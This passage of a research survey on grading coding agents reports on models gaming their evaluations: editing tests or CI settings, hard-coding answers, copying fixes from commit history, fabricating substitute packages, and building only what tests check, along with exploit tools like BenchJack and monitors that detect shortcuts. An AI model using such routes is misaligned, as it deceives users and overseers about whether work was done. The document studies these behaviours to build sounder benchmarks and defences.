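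The paper's Best@3 results are probably a better guide than the win rates to how many issues the models solved. Best@3 counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, and the four models scored between 0.55 and 0.59. These scores are well below the win rates in the table, which would be very unlikely if "success" meant the same as a win.

Xu and colleagues correctly warn that a high win rate can also indicate weak reviewer tests, and they advise reading it together with the two pass rates. But the pass rates cannot reveal vacuous tests. A reviewer that writes only vacuous tests has a pass rate of 1.00, because all of its tests pass on the golden patch.

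The reviewer pass rate ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, so between 28% and 41% of reviewers' tests were invalid because they failed on the golden patch. Against GPT-4o, Claude could have gained a point as a reviewer in at most 10% of battles. If it wrote one test per battle and lost a point for each one that failed on the golden patch, it would have averaged −0.25 at best, which is lower than the score of a reviewer that checked nothing.

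Every submitter in SwingArena faces the same four reviewers, so the average across a row is fairer than any single match. Fixed prompts, pinned containers and a temperature of 0 make the results more repeatable. Xu and colleagues also repeated a smaller sampling experiment with three random seeds and found little variation. But the results can still be biased if the same weak test appears every time.

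### Changing what earns a point

A simple improvement would be to run the patch and the test separately before combining them. If the patch fails the project's existing checks, the submitter loses and the reviewer gets nothing for that round. If the test fails on the golden patch, the grader discards it before it can affect the submitter. The grader runs the two together only if both have passed. This would stop a reviewer from gaining a point with a vacuous test when the patch is broken.

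The grader should also credit the reviewer only for failures that the reviewer's test causes. Running the patch with and without the test does not guarantee this. If the existing checks fail by chance in 5% of runs, then 4.75% of the time (0.95 × 0.05) a sound patch will pass alone but fail in the combined run, even with a test that checks nothing. The grader can avoid this by scoring the reviewer only on the new test's result, which it looks up by name. It should then repeat the test on both patches to check that the result is stable.

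Lu and colleagues take a similar approach in SWEPatchTest. A test gets credit for rejecting a patch only if it fails consistently because of the program's behaviour. A missing result or an infrastructure error earns no credit for accepting or rejecting the patch but still counts in the denominator, so a test suite cannot raise its score by crashing.

Neither change helps when the reviewer is weak. Fixing that requires running every patch against the same tests. A benchmark could do this by pooling the valid tests that all reviewers wrote for an issue, so that a submitter would no longer gain from an easy opponent. Reviewers likewise need to be tested on a common set of patches. SWEPatchTest provides one, with an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task.

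Pooling tests can make over-strict tests more damaging. If each of 20 tests has an independent 3% chance of rejecting a particular correct patch, the patch has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Builders therefore need to run the pool on several correct patches first and fix or remove any test that rejects one.

| Change | Weak reviewer | Broken patch | Over-strict test | Chance failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
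| Run patch and test separately first | No effect | Solves it | No effect | Small help |
| Credit only failures the test causes | No effect | Solves it | No effect | Large help, with repeated runs |
| Give every patch the same tests | Solves the unequal treatment | No effect | May make it worse | May make it worse |
| Check tests on several correct patches | No effect | No effect | Large help | Some help |

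Xu and colleagues note that running full pipelines repeatedly takes far more time and computing power than a static benchmark. The extra runs would add to both. A pool would save some model calls, because reviewers would write their tests once instead of for each opponent.

### SWE-Duel and its bank of planted bugs

*SWE-Duel*, a more recent contest between coding agents, uses a known bug instead of asking a reviewer to find one. The Red agent adds a feature to a real project and hides a subtle bug in the same change. The Blue agent reviews the change and must fix the bug without removing the feature. The contest uses 15 projects across five language groups.

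Before a challenge enters the contest, it must pass checks on the form of the change, the tests for the feature and the tests for the bug, as well as a review by a simulated Blue agent. No model judges the answers, and Blue wins only if the project's old tests, the feature's tests and the hidden bug-fix tests all pass. The scorer records these three results separately, so an evaluator can see whether Blue missed the bug, broke the feature or damaged something else.

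SWE-Duel stores accepted challenges in a bank and uses them in a fixed order, so different Blue agents can face the same ones. It runs tests in containers without network access and leaves out tests that failed before the contest. This design avoids many of SwingArena's problems because the grader checks each challenge before a second agent's score depends on it.

A valid repair can still be rejected if the hidden tests pass only with one particular fix. A flaky test would also give Red an undeserved win, since Blue needs all three groups to pass. Planted bugs may differ from those developers introduce by accident. Finding a bug in a change that certainly contains one is also easier than deciding whether a patch has a bug at all, because the agent never has to accept a correct patch.

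### Rewards for training testers

Researchers have also set a coder against a tester to train models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more points. Careless scoring does more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the models learn to exploit it.

Lee and colleagues run each generated test on a reference solution before awarding any points. They remove the tests that fail, then reward the tester for the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one remaining test. If the valid tests catch four of six programs, this part of the reward is 0.667. Another part rewards the share of tests that are valid. A tester could maximise that share by writing a single trivial test, so if there are fewer tests than a set minimum, this part depends on the number of valid tests instead.

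Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, use separate models for the coder and the tester. In their account, a single model in both roles can learn to write trivial tests if it can see its own code, because the points it gains for passing outweigh those it loses for weak testing. Separating the roles lets the tester read the code and aim at its weaknesses. The tester's reward combines validity with difficulty, and for each problem the system keeps earlier tests that the coder failed and uses them again. With H as the coder's pass rate on those earlier tests and N as its pass rate on the new ones, the difficulty part is

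(H − N + 1) / 2

If the coder passes 80% of the earlier tests and 50% of the new ones, the tester gets 0.65. The score depends less on the current coder's skill because a general improvement raises both pass rates.

The balance between validity and difficulty strongly affects test quality. For the smallest model, weighting the two equally gave a combined test-quality score of 7.14, while rewarding difficulty alone gave 3.94. Rewarding validity alone led to trivial tests. The benefit to the coder was modest. With equal weights, it averaged 56.95% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 56.23% when it trained on human-written tests and 55.88% when one model played both roles. For the largest model, the three methods differed by less than 0.4 points.

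Other systems score the tester only against programs known to be wrong, so it never loses points because a program is correct, as it can in Algorithm 1. In *ATGen* (2025), a reference solution checks the test's expected output, and human-written tests confirm that the program being tested is faulty. The two-stage method of Xu, Zhang and colleagues likewise gives a point only if the test passes on the reference and fails on a known wrong program. Such points are rare at first, so the method first trains the tester only to write valid tests, then to catch faults.

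These methods mostly train on short programming problems with one right output for each input, so a test that passes on the reference solution will seldom reject another correct program. A single reference is less reliable in a large repository, where good patches can differ in details that the issue leaves open. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that Lee and colleagues' adversarial method still depends on a reference. In *ACE* (2026), the adversary writes inputs without expected outputs, which avoids wrong expected values but leaves the test with no right answer to check against.

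*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial scoring to real repositories. The agent writes a patch and a test. The system then runs the test on altered patches and on the agent's other attempts at the same issue, but only those that the benchmark's own tests reject. The test earns credit for the share it catches, plus a bonus for catching all of them. A catch counts only if an assertion fails, so a crash earns nothing.

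The agent also loses 0.5 points for accepting its own patch when the patch is incorrect, and 0.25 for rejecting it when it is correct. A vacuous test accepts any patch, so it scores 0 with a correct patch and −0.5 with an incorrect one. Solving the issue is worth 3 points, more than all the other parts of the reward combined, so an agent cannot make up for a wrong patch by writing a clever test.

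On a fixed set of patches, tests from the fully trained model rejected 87.4% of incorrect patches, up from 73.0% after an earlier stage of training, and also accepted more of the correct ones. Precision, the share of accepted patches that were correct, rose from 26.8% for the untrained model to 41.7%, so more than half of the patches that the trained model's tests accepted were still wrong by the benchmark's standard.

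## Patches that interfere with their own grading

Weak tests let honest mistakes through, but a patch can also pass by interfering with the grader, for example by changing the test it would have failed. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without doing the intended task. The grader has to run the patched code, usually in the same container as the tests and often in the same process, so the code can affect the test results. A patch can also edit the files that set the pipeline's rules, because they are in the repository.

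The problem is older than language models. GenProg tried to repair several programs, including the PHP interpreter. Wu and colleagues note that in the setup Qi and colleagues audited, the patched interpreter was used in judging its own tests, so a patch that damaged the interpreter could also damage the judging. GenProg could not have planned such a patch, but its search could keep one that passed.

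*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that SWE-bench has a similar weakness. Its grader restores the known test files before running the tests but leaves in place other files that the patch has added. It then reads the results from inside the container, where the patch could have changed them.

### Routes to an unearned pass

There are four general ways a model could pass the `parse_duration` task without solving it. Its patch could change the test for "1h30m" to expect 60, change the settings so that the test never runs, or return 90 for that exact text and nothing else. The model could also copy the contributor's fix from a later commit left in the container.

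In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team measured how often its Qwen-Turbo model used such methods on training tasks built from GitHub pull requests. An automated reviewer read the full log of each attempt. Overall, the model passed 60.0% of attempts.

| Route | Behaviour in the log | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tests or expected outputs | Tampering with tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
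| Altered settings or test selection | Tampering with the grading setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Code fitted to the tests | Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Code fitted to the tests | Aiming the patch at the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Solutions found elsewhere | Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Solutions found elsewhere | Looking up the fix externally | 7.0% | 61.7% |
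| Solutions found elsewhere | Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team had already deleted later commits from the repositories and disabled the network for tasks that did not need it. The model still searched the history in a fifth of attempts, but those attempts passed slightly less often than average. Attempts that found the actual solution were rare and passed most often. These results are only associations. A model may tamper mainly when it is stuck on a hard task, so the low pass rates for tampering do not show that it never helps.

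Leaving later commits in a repository can substantially inflate a model's score. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues, it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the commit history.

### When the pipeline itself needs repair

A SWE-bench patch has little legitimate reason to edit the grading files, but in CI repair editing them may be the right fix, for example when GitHub has withdrawn a machine image. However, a model could also make a failing pipeline pass by removing the job that failed or relaxing the rule that the code broke, and the final status would be the same as for a real repair.

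Muna and colleagues allow patches to edit workflow and configuration files in CI-Repair-Bench because many real failures need such changes. They describe the grader as rerunning the original workflow, but they do not explain what happens when the patch has edited it. On a push, GitHub uses the workflow file in the pushed commit. Unless the benchmark's script restores the original file after applying the patch, the model's edited workflow determines the result. If the script does restore it, a legitimate repair to the workflow has no effect.

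Even restoring the workflow file would not protect every rule, since projects often keep linter and test settings in separate files. Muna and colleagues require that a repair introduce no new CI failures, but a patch could meet that requirement by disabling a check that would otherwise fail. They don't describe comparing the checks before and after the patch, or reviewing passing patches for removed or loosened checks.

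Their rule that a patch may modify only existing files gives some accidental protection. Taken literally, it would prevent exploitation of the SWE-bench weakness above, which depends on adding a file, but a model could still loosen settings in an existing file.

This gap probably had little effect on the published scores, because the repair system that Muna and colleagues tested only edited places it had linked to the failure. An agent that can edit anything has many more ways to interfere with its grading. Only 107 of GPT-5-mini's patches passed, so a person could check all of them for loosened rules.

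A CI-repair benchmark could also record which jobs, steps and tests run with the developer's reference fix, then require the same ones to run with the model's patch. Someone would still need to review changes to the rules those checks apply, because a linter can run in full with half its rules switched off. Comparing those changes with the reference fix would help, since developers sometimes loosen a rule for good reasons.

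### What a deliberate attack can achieve

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an automated auditor that runs on a coding agent. It analyzes a benchmark's code, lists the flaws and builds an exploit to get the highest score without solving any tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits scored nearly 100% on nine of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score meaningless. But BenchJack had instructions to cheat and time to study the grader, so its results show that cheating is possible on these benchmarks, not how any model earned its published score.

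Rajan also used deliberate attacks, but asked for patches that passed a task's tests without solving the issue. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, patches that behaved differently from the golden patch passed the tests for 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%). With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One patch applied database security settings only when the file names exactly matched those in the test. Many of the differences were less serious. With Sonnet 5.5, passing patches differed from the golden patch on an input described in the issue in only 21.8% of tasks.

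Rajan's results for another benchmark, DeepSWE, show that a grader can be vulnerable to attack even when few, if any, submitted patches exploit it. A single round of attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8%). A model reviewer judged 12 of the 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard to be wrong (0.9%), and some of those may have been honest mistakes.

### How often models do it unprompted

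*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a workspace where cheating was easy because the agents could read and edit the test cases and the script that ran them. In nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

Cheating was rare on those 145 problems. Codex with GPT-5 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro each cheated once, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 cheated three times. On the nine faulty problems, Codex hard-coded answers to particular test cases four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. The rate was much higher on the faulty problems, though nine is a tiny sample.

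Those three models date from 2025. Gabor and colleagues also tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common setup. They found no clear trend over time across all developers, although cheating rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models solve more of these problems honestly, so the models may still cheat on harder ones.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made every task in *ImpossibleBench* impossible to pass honestly. They took problems from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. One version has a single wrong expected value, and another has two tests that require different results for the same input. They told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty test, so any model that passed had broken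 these instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong value, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, its pass rate fell from 92% with a looser prompt to 1% with the strictest. Gabor and colleagues point out that some of this behaviour is arguably harmless, because a user may want a plainly wrong test corrected.

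*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports results on 2026 models used as agents that install a project's dependencies and get its tests running. Matter built four small repositories that each needed a package the agents could not obtain, such as one on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent invented a substitute package or changed the tests.

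When Qwen3.5 Plus ran in SetupX, an existing setup system, all 16 runs ended in a fabricated pass. After Matter added an explicit rule against writing a substitute, 15 of 24 runs still produced one. SetupX has its own verification agents, but it recorded most of these runs as successes. A substitute package could also make some pipelines with dependency failures in CI-Repair-Bench pass. Every case there has an honest repair, though, so fabricated passes should be less common than in Matter's impossible tasks.

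These studies suggest that models cheat often when they cannot solve a task but rarely when they can. Unfair tests therefore distort scores by failing honest models and by rewarding models that fit their code to the tests. SWE-bench limits this fitting by hiding its tests. A CI-repair task cannot hide everything, because the model needs to see the failed check to repair it.

### Building only what the checks examine

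A model can also get a misleading score without touching the grader. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, to recreate an interactive data table in a different web framework. They asked for a library that other programs could import, but the grader ran its 222 behaviour tests on a demonstration page, because the table's behaviour is visible only when a page uses it.

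Each model did three runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 18. In two conditions, the agent could run the tests and see which failed, but could not read the test code. Afterwards, the researchers checked whether the page used the library for selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the grid.

| Access to the tests | Scores out of 222 | Runs where the page bypassed the library for at least one function |
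|---|---|---|
| None | 148–189 | 0 of 6 |
| Could run them, with a warning that they were not the goal | 161–222 | 2 of 6 |
| Could run them, without the warning | 221–222 | 5 of 6 |

The score of 161 came from a GPT-5.5 agent that could have run the tests but never did. The other 11 runs with access to the tests all scored 221 or 222. In seven of them, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, leaving the library's version unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run had no library, only a single 1,758-line file.

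Ma and colleagues confirmed the pattern by disabling parts of the library. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. In a Claude run with the same perfect score, switching off that code made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

They do not call this reward hacking, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. The agents did not alter the grader, but a user who asked for a library would have received one that did not work as requested. The experiment covers one task with few runs, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The prompts in the last two conditions also differed in more than the warning, so the warning alone may not explain the gap between them. Developers of other benchmarks can look for the same problem with little effort by switching off the requested code and checking that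 the tests then fail.

### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore protected files before grading | Edits to known tests and settings | Files nobody listed, and code that changes results as it runs | Blocks legitimate repairs to those files |
| Judge results outside the patch's environment | Tampering with reported results | Code fitted to the tests | A redesigned grader |
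| Withhold tests | Code fitted to particular test cases | Tampering with results | Less feedback for honest work |
| Remove later project history | Copying the fix from a later commit | Fixes found online or memorised in training | Small, if earlier history remains |
| Review edits and logs | Shortcuts that the reviewer recognises | Unfamiliar or well-hidden shortcuts | Model calls, readers' time and false alarms |
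| Try empty and bad patches first | Flaws that the trial patches expose | Flaws that they miss | Small for the trials, larger for the repairs |

Restoring files works best against models that cheat in the simplest way, by editing the tests. When Claude models cheated on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks, which have contradictory tests, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. Making the tests read-only was therefore particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, but it helped less with OpenAI's models, which used a wider range of methods.

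Isolation offers stronger protection, but it is hard to add later. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the flaws in each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but new ones replaced them, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had better separation between agent and grader from the start, and three rounds of patching brought their share of exploitable tasks below 10%. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. In a separate project that Rajan describes, researchers combined an isolated grader with repeated attacks and fixes. Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench then succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 69.9%.

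Ordinary unit tests are difficult to isolate completely from the patched code because they call it directly. A grader outside the container could instead send "1h30m" to the patched program and check that the answer is 90. This suits programs with a command line or web interface, but most projects' existing tests would need rewriting. GitHub's hosted runners do not provide this separation, because a job runs the patch and its tests on the same machine.

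When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but models solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable tasks. EvilGenie gives less reason to rely on hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and compared the results with the verdicts of an LLM that read the finished code. The withheld tests added little, since they raised false alarms about honest solutions that had missed an edge case and passed three of Claude Code's solutions that relied on shortcuts. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as the judge missed no known case of cheating and raised one false alarm.

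That comparison rests on only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers did not read most of the unflagged solutions. Contest solutions are also short. In ImpossibleBench, LLM monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve whole repositories. Detection rates on a CI benchmark are likely to be closer to the second range, so the benchmark should keep its withheld tests.

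The full log of an attempt can show behaviour that the final patch does not, such as a visit to the original pull request. The Qwen team monitored these logs while training Qwen-Turbo and penalised attempts that matched known shortcuts.

| Attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
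| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total fell by almost eight points while the share of clean passes rose by 20, so a leaderboard showing only the total would have ranked the worse model higher. However, the team used the same monitor in training and to count shortcuts, so any shortcut it could not recognise was counted as clean. To reduce this risk, the team regularly had an agent read recent attempts and add new patterns to the monitor.

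Testing the grader before use is the cheapest of these defences. An empty patch should always fail, and for a CI-repair benchmark, so should a patch that only removes the failing check. Zhong and colleagues tested their altered SWE-bench tasks with the original fix and an empty patch, both of which should have failed. At least one passed on 8.8% of the tasks with a wrong value, and they removed those tasks. Rajan's attacks and checks on SWE-bench Verified cost $14.36 in model calls.

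The trial patches also need checking, because a patch intended to be wrong may be correct. When Rajan did not show the attacker the golden patch, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches matched it. The newer attacker's higher success rate is a reason to repeat these trials as models improve.

Giving the model an acceptable way to stop can prevent some cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. In Matter's simple setup agent, a direct rule and a clear way to report the problem eliminated fabrication in all 16 runs with Qwen3.5 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. CI-Repair-Bench's scoring has no such option, so a model that correctly reports that it cannot find a repair gets zero, the same score as one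 that submits a bad patch.

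## Passing checks compared with a maintainer's decision to merge

A model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified could resolve 60% of the issues in a real project only if the project's maintainers were willing to merge the patches that pass. Many readers overlook this condition when they interpret the score. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked maintainers to review such patches to test whether they would merge them.

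### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a test tool). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 47 golden patches and 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who had written each patch. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

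The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. Some of these rejections were probably due to personal taste, and others to standards that have changed since the original merge. METR treats 68% as the realistic ceiling and divides each model's acceptance rate by it.

Suppose a model passes the tests on 58 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 23 of those 58 patches, a gap of 35 points. Adjusting the merge rate by dividing it by 0.68 raises it from 23% to 34% and narrows the gap to 24 points. METR's actual average gaps were almost the same, at 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. In the example, that share is 60% before the adjustment and 41% after.

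With only 47 human patches, the true ceiling could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%. That would put the adjusted gap in the example between 15 and 29 points, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The maintainers rejected patches that did not fix the issue, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to having only quality problems. The gap therefore includes both false accepts and working code that the maintainers wanted written differently.

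METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, they reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. METR did not choose these patches at random, and with so few issues, the true share of issues with a valid failed patch could be as high as 19%. Reviewers who reject a third of merged human patches would probably also reject some valid patches that failed the tests. The result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's finding of unfair tests in the same benchmark.

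The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a request for changes, so METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. All five models are now old, and the study provides little evidence about whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

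### How a full pipeline would change the gap

METR could not keep CI running on such old versions of the code, so the maintainers saw no linter or test results. They knew only that the patches had passed an automated grader, which ran SWE-bench's selected tests. A full pipeline might have caught some of the style faults and broken code that led maintainers to reject patches. A benchmark that grades with CI would then have failed those patches too, so the gap METR found between passing the grader and being merged could be smaller for such a benchmark.

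A smaller gap would not necessarily mean much better grading. In the example, suppose the pipeline fails 10 of the 35 passing patches that maintainers would reject and 3 of the 23 they would merge. The model's score falls from 58% to 45%. Maintainers would merge 20 of those 45 patches, so the unadjusted gap shrinks from 35 points to 25. But the share of passing patches that maintainers would merge rises only from 40% to 44%. Measuring the real effect would require running the projects' pipelines on METR's patches and comparing the verdicts one by one.

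Some of maintainers' objections are also hard to write as checks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which a C++ program has to send all its warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer who wrote the task considered this reason enough to refuse the patch.

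### Newer models and real merges

FrontierCode is the closest thing to a maintainer study of 2026 models, although maintainers write its criteria in advance and do not review each patch. More than 20 maintainers built its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

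These scores combine correctness with quality, so they do not show how often maintainers would reject a patch that passes CI. Cognition, which makes the benchmark, also sells a coding agent. The June scores are already out of date because Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025, which Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou collected from everyday use. Developers merged about 80% of them, twice the unadjusted rate in METR's study. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer read the agent's code, made any necessary fixes and handled the merge, whereas METR's design left out such fixes.

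A merge doesn't prove quality either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same repositories. At the time of the merge, the pull requests that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi and colleagues timed 30 merged changes meant to improve speed and found that nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

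Maintainers also reject pull requests for reasons that no grader of code could predict. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied 33,000 agent pull requests in *An Empirical Study of Failed Agentic Pull Requests in GitHub*, and list duplicates and reviewers who never responded alongside CI failures as reasons pull requests were not merged. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers usually gave no reason when they closed or flagged low-quality AI submissions. The reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked machine-made.

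*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who did not reject code simply because AI wrote it. They wanted it to have a limited scope, a rationale, and testing beyond CI. They also wanted a contributor who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge, but a benchmark patch has no contributor to do this.

Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the database query engine Apache DataFusion, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that he still sees a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. Benchmarks based on resolved issues largely avoid problems nobody has, because the project has already decided that each problem was worth fixing, a judgement that a contributor's agent has to make itself.

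### Edits that no test needs

Suppose a patch for `parse_duration` handles "1h30m" correctly but also catches every error and returns 0. If no test covers invalid input, the build, the linter and the tests all pass. A user who types "abc" now gets a duration of zero instead of an error.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured how common such additions are in 7,660 passing patches by 18 models. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. For a patch with n blocks of code, u of them unneeded,

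share of needed code = (n − u) / n

On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of a patch's code blocks were unneeded. When researchers ran extra inputs through the program with and without these blocks, 89% of the blocks they tested changed its behaviour, for example by hiding an error. The rest, such as a check that repeated an earlier one, had no effect.

By this measure, the agents did slightly better than the human developers, whose patches averaged 13.6% unneeded code on the same tasks. But the tests also miss needed code. A stricter check, which compared behaviour with the developer's patch, put the agents 4.5 percentage points behind, though it favours developers because it takes their patch as the standard. The study is good evidence that unneeded code gets past the tests, but it does not settle whether agents write more of it than people do.

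Patch size is a poor substitute for this measurement. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the extra edits added tests or documentation, which a reviewer might welcome. A higher pass rate also did not mean less unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, pass rates had almost no correlation with the share of needed code. On DeepSWE, which has longer tasks, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

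Goel and colleagues recommend reporting both the pass rate and the share of code that is needed. Removing the unneeded code automatically is riskier. When their tool used only tests that the agent could see, it removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. As a result, 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task.

### Adding a human or LLM reviewer

A benchmark can cover some of what the checks miss by adding a reviewer, either a person, a person with a rubric (a written list of requirements), or a language model. Several of the studies below report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

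| Grader | Agreement with people | Cost | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with their own rubrics | Kappa 0.31 between raters | Skilled time for every patch | Different views of the cause and of acceptable changes |
| People with a shared rubric | Kappa 0.66 between raters | One rubric per bug, then time for every patch | Requirements that fit only the golden patch |
| LLM with a shared rubric | Kappa 0.57, or 0.75 on clear cases | One rubric per bug, then model calls | 35% of the patches it accepts are invalid |
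| SWE-Judge | People confirmed 95.6% of its verdicts on patches | 3 to 4 minutes per patch | Inflated scores without a golden patch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | Not measured against independent reviewers | $0.12 per patch | Accepts 45% of wrong patches |

The first three rows come from *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers. Three of the researchers judged 52 patches that had made a failing test pass, each using a rubric they had written. They disagreed about the cause of the bug, unnecessary changes and requirements beyond basic function. Even the same person reached different verdicts with different rubrics. Three new raters who shared carefully prepared rubrics agreed much more often. This makes METR's 68% less surprising, since its maintainers had no shared rubric.

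To reduce the work, Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric from each bug report and golden patch. Two developers then checked each draft, and 44 of the 50 needed changes, some because they required details of the golden patch. The model used the finished rubrics to grade 115 patches. It did well on the 70% of patches where the human raters had all agreed from the start, but less well on the full set, so it was weakest on the patches where the raters had initially disagreed and help would be most useful.

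In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) built SWE-Judge, an LLM agent that can run code, to grade a benchmark in which agents set up a project, fix an issue and write the tests. To grade a fix, SWE-Judge works out the requirements from the issue and the golden patch, checks the submitted code against them, then runs the tests and interprets the logs. It gives up to two points for the code and two for the test run, and a task counts as solved only if it earns all four.

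The 95.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 113 patches behind it, 93 were cases where SWE-Judge and the ordinary test script had disagreed, and the annotators read SWE-Judge's reasoning before deciding which was right, so a persuasive explanation could have swayed them. Percent agreement also can't be compared directly with kappa. Two raters who each approve 90% of patches at random would agree 82% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

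Replacing the judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 changed solve rates by less than three points and preserved the ranking of the coding models. The totals therefore seem to depend little on which of these judges is used, though two judges can produce the same solve rate while passing different patches. Without the golden patch, SWE-Judge's scores for reading the code rose by 18.4 points, so it may score patches too high on new problems with no accepted fix. It also depends on a commercial model that its provider can change or withdraw.

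Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three newer reviewers, all Claude 5.5 models, on 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The reviewers could read the repository and run their own tests, but were not given the golden patch. Of the 90 patches, 55 were wrong according to the stronger SWE-ABS tests, with some labels corrected by hand.

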